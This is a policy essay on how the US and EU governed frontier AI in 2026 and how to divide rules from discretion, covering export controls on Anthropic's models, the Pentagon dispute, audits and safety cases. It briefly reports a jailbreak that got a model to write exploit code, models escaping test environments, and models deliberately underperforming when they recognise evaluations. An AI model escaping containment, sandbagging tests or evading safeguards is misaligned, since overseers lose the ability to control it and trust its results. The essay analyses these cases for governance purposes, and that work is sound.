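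Even a precise promise leaves the company to decide when it applies. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in a published document that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. An outsider would find it very hard to prove either wrong.

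A duty to follow a published framework still does some good. A company that might otherwise quietly ignore its promises has to announce that it is weakening them and explain why, and employees who report a serious danger have legal protection. This matters most when customers, investors or legislators care about the explanation.

The EU's version is stronger, at least on paper. A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office its full framework and explain each update. The Act's own duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies whatever the framework contains, so the Commission could treat a weakened framework as a breach. California has no such duty, so its attorney general can punish a developer for violating its framework but not for having a weak one.

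Both versions also depend on what the developer can foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that duties to manage one's own risks are based on the assumption that a firm can predict and control them, and autonomous AI makes both harder. In Britain, an outside regulator checks a reactor's safety case for what its author missed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation to put outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who can look at the equipment as well as the paperwork.

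## Case-by-case government control of frontier AI in the United States

The federal government has no frontier AI law like California's or the EU's. In 2026 it controlled the most capable models through an executive order, letters to individual companies, contract terms and voluntary promises, and officials decided most questions one company at a time.

### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

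On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licences or permits for releasing models.

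A model is covered if its skill at cyberattacks passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. This may work as a rule for the NSA, but it works more like discretion for a developer that has not seen the benchmark, because the developer cannot check its own model and has to ask whether it is covered. Publishing the test could help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold, but keeping it secret gives up the advance knowledge that Kaplow counted in favour of rules. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court.

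In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. In late July *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the framework, due on August 1, as nearly finished. The administration had not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In early November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were refusing to release any information about it.

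### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive work.

On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either version. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

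Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither had been applied to an AI model before. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power.

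The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials described the evidence only verbally. The officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit a vulnerability.

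Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But these are the company's own tests, and the government has not published its assessment.

Few people outside the Commerce Department had a chance to check the decision. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through such a review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another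 part of Commerce.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

The order ended through negotiation. On June 26 a second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with computing power to test them. According to Enterprise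 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The president's order four weeks earlier had expressly not required such approval.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before launch. On June 26 it announced that it would first release them to a small group of partners, as the government had requested, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within weeks.

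The government used no legal power over OpenAI and gave no public reasons, so a court had no formal decision to review. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes the treatment of the two companies as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

OpenAI may have been glad to cooperate, since a staged release gives defenders time to fix their software. But the request came within two weeks of Anthropic's shutdown, when a refusal must have looked risky. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

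### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic three months earlier, in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, the company's main line of models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

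On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations followed in March under two laws, which led to separate court cases:

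| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Which court reviewed it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

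In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memo. The official who wrote it complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government backed away from this claim. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official was still emailing Anthropic about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

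Judge Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, and that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The judge accepted that the department could buy its AI from anyone it liked.

The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, reports that the majority did not think the 2018 law required a bad motive. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves through training, and the department cannot use an old version forever, so a future version might refuse a lawful military task even if Anthropic meant well. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic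 for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. It also thought the lack of advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic had since argued its case to the department and lost.

Judge Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering deliberate subversion. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

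The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the results suggest, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. They differ more over why the department acted, and the evidence for retaliation looks stronger. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before the military uses it. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, but that is true of any developer's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single the company out.

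The America First Policy Institute defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms but a weaker one to label the company a security risk, which also hurts its other business. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the department had to act too quickly to use a milder measure, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that the department could simply have stopped buying from the company.

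The case also shows how overlapping powers weaken the limits on each. An official with two similar laws can rely on the one with fewer conditions, just as banks moved loans to wherever the capital rule was lightest. Congress restricted section 3252 to adversaries, but that did not prevent Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation remains in force.

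### The White House Accord

The administration has also asked companies to make promises about how they run themselves. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

Under the voluntary Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before they have common standards to audit against. They can use that time to learn how each company works. A more lasting problem is that the companies hire their own auditors.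 Factories in Gujarat did the same, and their auditors routinely reported false pollution readings.

A company that misses one of these dates does not break a law merely by doing so. What makes such a promise binding in practice is mostly what else the government could do to the company. Suppose early government access to a new model would delay its release by five days and cost the developer $50 million, while a forced withdrawal like the one in June would cost it $500 million. The developer should cooperate if refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than

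50 ÷ 500 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

Few developers would have estimated the risk to be that high before June 2026. After that they had an example, and officials did not have to repeat the threat. Banks give in to informal demands from examiners for similar reasons. The calculation does not depend on whether early access makes anyone safer, so the same threat could also secure a useless or improper concession worth up to $50 million.

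Publicity and contracts add to the pressure. A company that has publicly signed an agreement with the president would be embarrassed to abandon it and might fear losing government work. California can also enforce any promise that a company copies into the safety framework the state requires. But if all six companies missed the same deadline, the federal threat would be as hard to believe as a threat to close every reactor in a region. A new president might also lose interest in the Accord.

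### Why officials might need a free hand

Speed is the most obvious advantage of deciding case by case. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after Anthropic released the models, whereas writing a regulation usually takes months. If the jailbreak had let anyone attack power grids or banks, a delay of even a week could have been disastrous. The Commerce Department acted on a suspicion, while nuclear officials did not order a shutdown at Davis-Besse partly because they thought they needed proof of danger.

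Officials may also have evidence that they cannot publish. If U.S. agencies learned that a foreign intelligence service was already using a jailbreak, explaining the order could reveal how they found out. A public rule might be hard to apply to such evidence, and an open hearing could be impossible.

Officials also had no settled tests to write into a rule. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It also doubts that any developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule requiring withdrawal after any jailbreak would have kept almost every model off the market. A rule that counted only universal jailbreaks, which unlock many harmful abilities, could have missed a narrow one that helped with a single devastating attack. Officials with discretion could restore access in stages,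 starting with organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

These arguments support a quick temporary order better than they support what followed. Once the models were off, the government had more than two weeks to put its reasons in writing, classified if necessary, and have someone outside the Commerce Department check them. The need for speed also does not explain why the voluntary framework was still unpublished months after its deadline.

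### Unknown criteria, favouritism and speech

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the American and British governments and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic still had to withdraw the model over what it considered a minor jailbreak. The government never said what Anthropic should have done differently, so other developers cannot tell from this case how strong their own safeguards must be. Customers cannot plan either, because a model they have built a product on could be withdrawn overnight in a dispute they know nothing about.

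Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The report that started the June episode came from Amazon, which develops its own AI models. Its chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Kessler would not confirm this and said the decision did not rest on a phone call. The government then sent Anthropic a legal order but made only a request to OpenAI. Outsiders have no published criteria for comparing the two decisions, although the difference has an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

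The danger to free speech is better documented, at least in the Pentagon's case. A federal judge found that the government punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the appeals court saw no such link in the designation it reviewed. Rasser notes that an observer could suspect the same hostility behind the June order, but his argument does not depend on it. Anthropic called that order a "misunderstanding". Even without retaliation, a developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has a reason not to criticize government policy, and this self-censorship cannot be measured. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

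### Steps between inaction and a shutdown

Rasser argues that the government lacked any trusted way to check the claim about Fable 5 and respond proportionately. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models and give it purpose-built emergency powers, enough money and safeguards against capture. The same process would apply to every developer whose models raise similar concerns, and allied countries could recognise each other's reviews.

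Rasser argues that such an agency would be less exposed to capture by companies and misuse by politicians than the existing arrangement is, because one company's unchecked claim can now lead to a worldwide shutdown. The June episode supports this, as far as the public record goes. But Japan's nuclear safety agency, also a permanent body with technical staff, came to depend on the companies it regulated.

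To respond proportionately, officials need a way to measure how serious a problem is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft such a measure for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might then have given Anthropic a week to block the technique while Fable 5 stayed available. If a single prompt had enabled many new kinds of attack, they could have suspended the model at once.

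Developers would benefit from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor. ARI wants the government to have the final say over safety standards and a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model. Anthropic has also asked for a legal process that would let the government block unsafe releases. But at the July hearing, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

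## How to divide rules and discretion for advanced AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to improvise because Congress had never settled which decisions about a dangerous AI model should follow a fixed rule and which should be left to an official's judgement. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several ways to divide these decisions.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles and adding rules as good practice settles, on two conditions. Regulators and outside evaluators must closely monitor how developers comply, which could involve safety cases, audits of whether a company follows its own policy, and perhaps officials based permanently in its offices. Governments must also quickly build enough expertise to judge the evidence. A few duties can be precise from the start, such as reporting specified facts about each model.

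The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if any of them is wrong. The second column is a judgement based on events up to December 2026:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Risks are changing fast and nobody understands them well | Mostly holds, though escapes from test environments are now a known hazard |
| Many safety practices are new | Holds for judging whether a model is safe, less so for containing it |
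| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly holds, but outsiders also find faults, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds, perhaps less for cyberattacks, where the NSA has its own benchmark |
| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules | Uncertain |
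| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably holds for the companies, less so for customers who build on their models |

Officials who know too little to write a rule may also know too little to judge a safety case. Schuett and colleagues reply that assessing a safety measure is much easier than specifying one, and that officials can consult outside experts. But the record of banks and reactors suggests that expertise is not enough if regulators are slow to act. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners found many of its faults, and NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, but neither agency followed through in time.

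American regulators also have too few legal powers. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can require developers to report incidents. The center's evaluations also focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so they may miss other ways a company could lose control of a model.

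The evidence on developers' incentives is more mixed than the table suggests. ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. But in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

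These facts are compatible if a cautious company loses ground to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses this argument to support shared limits on how capable models may become before developers prove their safeguards work. If the argument is right, common rules would help even well-meaning companies. But the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check, and those details would determine whether it restrained anyone.

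Safety practices have changed quickly. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, by August the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI conceded that the framework was out of date and began to rewrite it. A law that had copied the old framework would have needed rewriting too.

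By November, some of OpenAI's new practices were precise enough to write into a rule. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Nobody has equally precise rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A government can therefore write rules for containment while still relying on principles for release.

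Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation moved from detailed rules towards principles. Fire protection regulation went from a principle to a rule and then to an optional risk-based method. Regulators should therefore expect to loosen some rules as well as tighten some principles.

### Supervisors, procedures and preparation

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervising developers much as regulators supervise large banks. Congress or a parliament would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. At first they might mainly pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

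Supervisors would also see models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. A law could make this easier by covering companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends this approach for large developers. Covering companies would close the gap in California's law that exempts a leading model from some duties if it took too little computation to train.

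In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only if three conditions hold: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three.

The first condition is the hardest to establish, since California's disclosure law is less than a year old and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August. Still, a company's published frameworks and incident reports cannot easily reveal a danger the company has not recognised. The third condition depends on whether governments can hire good people. Wills wants supervisors to have technical expertise, a clearly defined scope, and strong protection for the secrets they handle, because their access would make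 them a target for hackers. These requirements are sensible, but none would have made Silicon Valley Bank's examiners act sooner.

ARI's defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model would give companies more protection against arbitrary decisions. ARI calls this a rules-based approach, but one ground for restricting a model is that it poses substantial risks to public safety, and deciding whether it does takes judgement. The procedure is the part a legislature can fix in advance, including who decides, what evidence they need and where the developer can appeal.

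Wills and ARI therefore disagree less than they first appear to. A supervisor could have wide freedom to look for problems but much less freedom in how to respond to them, as the evidence from Gujarat and American banks suggested.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose putting off most substantive rules, because they doubt that governments can predict how AI will develop and warn that a bad law is hard to remove. They would have governments spend almost any amount of public money on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, so that officials can regulate well if the need becomes clear. They think this approach would burden companies very little. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, for example, would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months.

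Winter and Bullock cite California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as a rule that would have quickly become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock want an agency to define which models a law covers, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can.

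Winter and Bullock's plan works only if officials recognise in time that rules are needed. The NRC also wanted clearer evidence before it closed Davis-Besse. Within three months of the essay's publication in April 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which looks like the kind of evidence Winter and Bullock wanted governments to prepare for. As a partial answer, they suggest writing conditional rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. Officials then have to agree on what would count as clear evidence before anyone has a stake in denying it.

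Preparation also creates a risk of abuse. Mehta warns that a later government could use a reporting system built for safety to coerce companies or punish critics. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this warning hard to dismiss. When legislatures give officials new powers and access to information, they should also limit how officials may use them.

### A capital requirement for AI models

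Mehta proposes an AI version of bank capital rules for models that companies use internally. The more damage a model could do, the more safeguards it would need, such as tighter isolation, slower deployment and extra audits. The measure of potential damage is

effective training computation × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach. The result is

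(2 × 10²⁶) × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10²⁵.

If a rival then builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy score falls to 0.25, which halves its result. The lower result would relax the safeguards on a model that is as dangerous as before, though Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry.

Reach is also a problem, because a model confined to a test environment has a reach close to zero and so looks almost harmless. But OpenAI had meant to confine the models that broke into Hugging Face. Mehta would set a small minimum for reach so that no highly capable model counts as free of risk. The score would still mostly reflect how far the company intends the model to reach, and the danger is that the model will get further.

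A second measure counts hours of expert testing and gives more weight to independent testers with good access. Mehta's provisional weights for access run from 1 for a model's full internals to 0.2 for ordinary use through a programming interface. If fully independent testers spend 500 hours with ordinary access, they earn the company only

500 × 1 × 0.2 = 100 hours of credit.

With full access, they would earn it 500. This gives a company a good reason to give outsiders more access, but hours measure effort, and testers can spend all of them looking in the wrong place. A third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely when testers pressure it.

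Mehta expects companies to manipulate all three measures, as banks did with their risk models, and borrows the idea of an output floor. Companies would have to publish their own estimate of potential damage beside one calculated from standard tables. Safeguards would also tighten when capabilities across the industry were growing quickly. Officials would have the final say over the tightening, as they do with the countercyclical buffer, whose formula European authorities largely ignored. Mehta accepts that critics could call the measures "estimates layered on estimates" and wants to try them in exercises first. At present the measures are better suited to starting a conversation between a supervisor and a company than to setting a legal limit.

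### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate in *Bounding the Black Box*. A regulator would first decide how often a system may fail and in what conditions. Testers would then calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, without needing to see inside it. This separates the political choice about acceptable risk from the technical job of measuring it. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the method came within 1% of the right answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

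A simpler test shows how much evidence such a certificate needs. If a system fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model passes all n tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. To show a failure rate below one in a million, they need about 3 million tests without a failure. Software can run that many, but a model that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate.

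The tests must also resemble real use. Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system and exclude deliberate attacks. This matters little for a brake, but someone who finds one prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can use it every time, however rare such prompts are. They also cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after trivial changes in wording. A certificate of this kind makes sense for a narrow product, but it would be weak evidence that a general-purpose model is safe from misuse.

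### Audits and safety cases

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors should have access to confidential records and staff so they can examine a developer's security, internal use of models and decision-making, not just its models' answers. They describe four levels of assurance and recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

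An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Audits required by law now would therefore catch carelessness more reliably than lying. This matters because companies do sometimes make false statements, as FirstEnergy did about Davis-Besse. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, since a new version of a model can make a month-old finding misleading.

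There are also too few auditors. ARI thinks the government must do the checking at first because there is no independent private market for it yet. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to oversee the auditors. They also want urgent work on ways to make auditors' pay depend less on the companies they audit. Gujarat's experience with factory auditors supports both ideas.

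OpenAI wants to develop safety cases of its own. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, behavioural tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

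Unlike a British reactor operator, OpenAI does not need an outside regulator to accept its safety reasoning. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy from 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue. The leaders may reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

The evidence about AI risk is also weaker than the evidence about reactors. An engineer can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get if a pump fails, because the physics is well known. AI developers mostly measure what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, which also depends on who would misuse the model, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. They find that industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine estimates of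 ordinary risk with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a frontier model, because engineers train it rather than design its internal workings piece by piece.

### Where the comparison with reactors and banks breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

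Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could examine every one of them closely instead of guessing which to inspect. Those companies also know far more about their models than officials do, and an accident could harm many outsiders. The same conditions led governments to put resident inspectors in nuclear plants and examiners in banks.

The differences affect what those inspectors could do:

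- **Speed.** AI capabilities change over weeks or months, while credit booms build up over years and British operators may review a reactor's safety case only once a decade. A supervisor has much less time to recognise a pattern, and a detailed rule has less time to repay the cost of writing it.
- **Accident data.** Researchers could show that German banks underestimated risk because they had thousands of actual defaults to compare with the predictions. AI has had no comparable series of disasters. Near misses, such as escapes from tests, are the best substitute, but only if companies report them.
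- **Copying.** A reactor that officials shut down stays where it is. If someone steals a model's weights, they can run it anywhere, and an order to the developer does nothing about the stolen copy. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent tool once a dangerous model has spread.
- **Shared weaknesses.** A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others. The cracked nozzles at plants by the same designer were a similar problem, but engineers had months to inspect those.
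- **Behaviour under test.** Mehta cites research in which models recognised evaluations and deliberately performed below their ability. Lehman Brothers made its accounts look better on four reporting dates a year, but its managers at least knew what they were doing. A developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test.

The last difference affects how regulators should read test results. A model that completes a difficult simulated cyberattack clearly has the skill, but one that fails may lack the skill, have had poor tools, or have recognised the test. A high score can therefore trigger legal duties automatically, but a low score should not automatically exempt a model from them.

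### Dividing five duties

The following division is a judgement based on the evidence above. No government has adopted it, and none of the works discussed here proposes all of it. It assumes that the law covers a few large developers and that the regulator has some technical staff.

| Duty | How precise | Who judges | What checks the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Precise minimum controls, plus a principle that the weights must be safe from likely attackers | The regulator, with outside testers who try to steal the weights | A second team repeats some of the tests |
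| Incident reports | Precise events and deadlines | Hardly anyone needs to | Reports from victims and employees, and spot checks of records |
| Capability tests | A precise trigger for high scores, judgement for low ones | Government evaluators | A second evaluator and unannounced tests |
| Release and wide internal use | A principle, supported by a safety case | The regulator | A deadline, written reasons and an independent appeal |
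| Emergency halts | Precise automatic stops inside the company, judgement for government orders | The developer first, then a named official | Government orders expire unless an outside panel extends them |

Suppose a developer is training a model without internet access, and a monitor detects that it has contacted an outside server. Stopping the job wastes $2 million of computing time. If the alarm is real, letting the job run could cause $200 million of damage. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real escape is more than

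2 ÷ 200 = 1%.

The stop should therefore be automatic, even if most alarms are false. OpenAI already has such a system, and its *Safety* news page lists another tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, Control Room, from November 9. A law could require every frontier developer to have an automatic stop and let inspectors trigger it in unannounced drills.

If the escape was real, the company must report it within 72 hours. The rule should cover any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, during research or after release, even if nobody is hurt. That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in without an argument about what "catastrophic" means. A company might still hide an incident, so employees need protection when they report one. Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's new protections cover only staff whose work involves catastrophic risks, which could leave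 out an engineer who happens to notice an escape.

After training, government evaluators test the model, and it completes more simulated cyberattacks than the law allows without further review. The developer must now submit a safety case before releasing the model or giving it to most of its own staff. If the model had scored below that threshold, the evaluators could still have asked for a safety case, but they would have had to explain in writing why they distrusted the result. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports stronger public institutions for testing models before release.

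The regulator has 60 days to accept or refuse the safety case. It may extend the deadline once, if it names the missing evidence. The model stays restricted in the meantime, as Hunterston's Reactor 3 stayed off. If the regulator still misses the deadline, its head must decide personally and publish the reasons. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming officials with paperwork, and automatic refusal would let officials delay without consequence. This is the most burdensome part of the scheme, and 60 days is a long time in AI, which is a reason to apply it only to models that cross the trigger or give evaluators a specific cause for concern.

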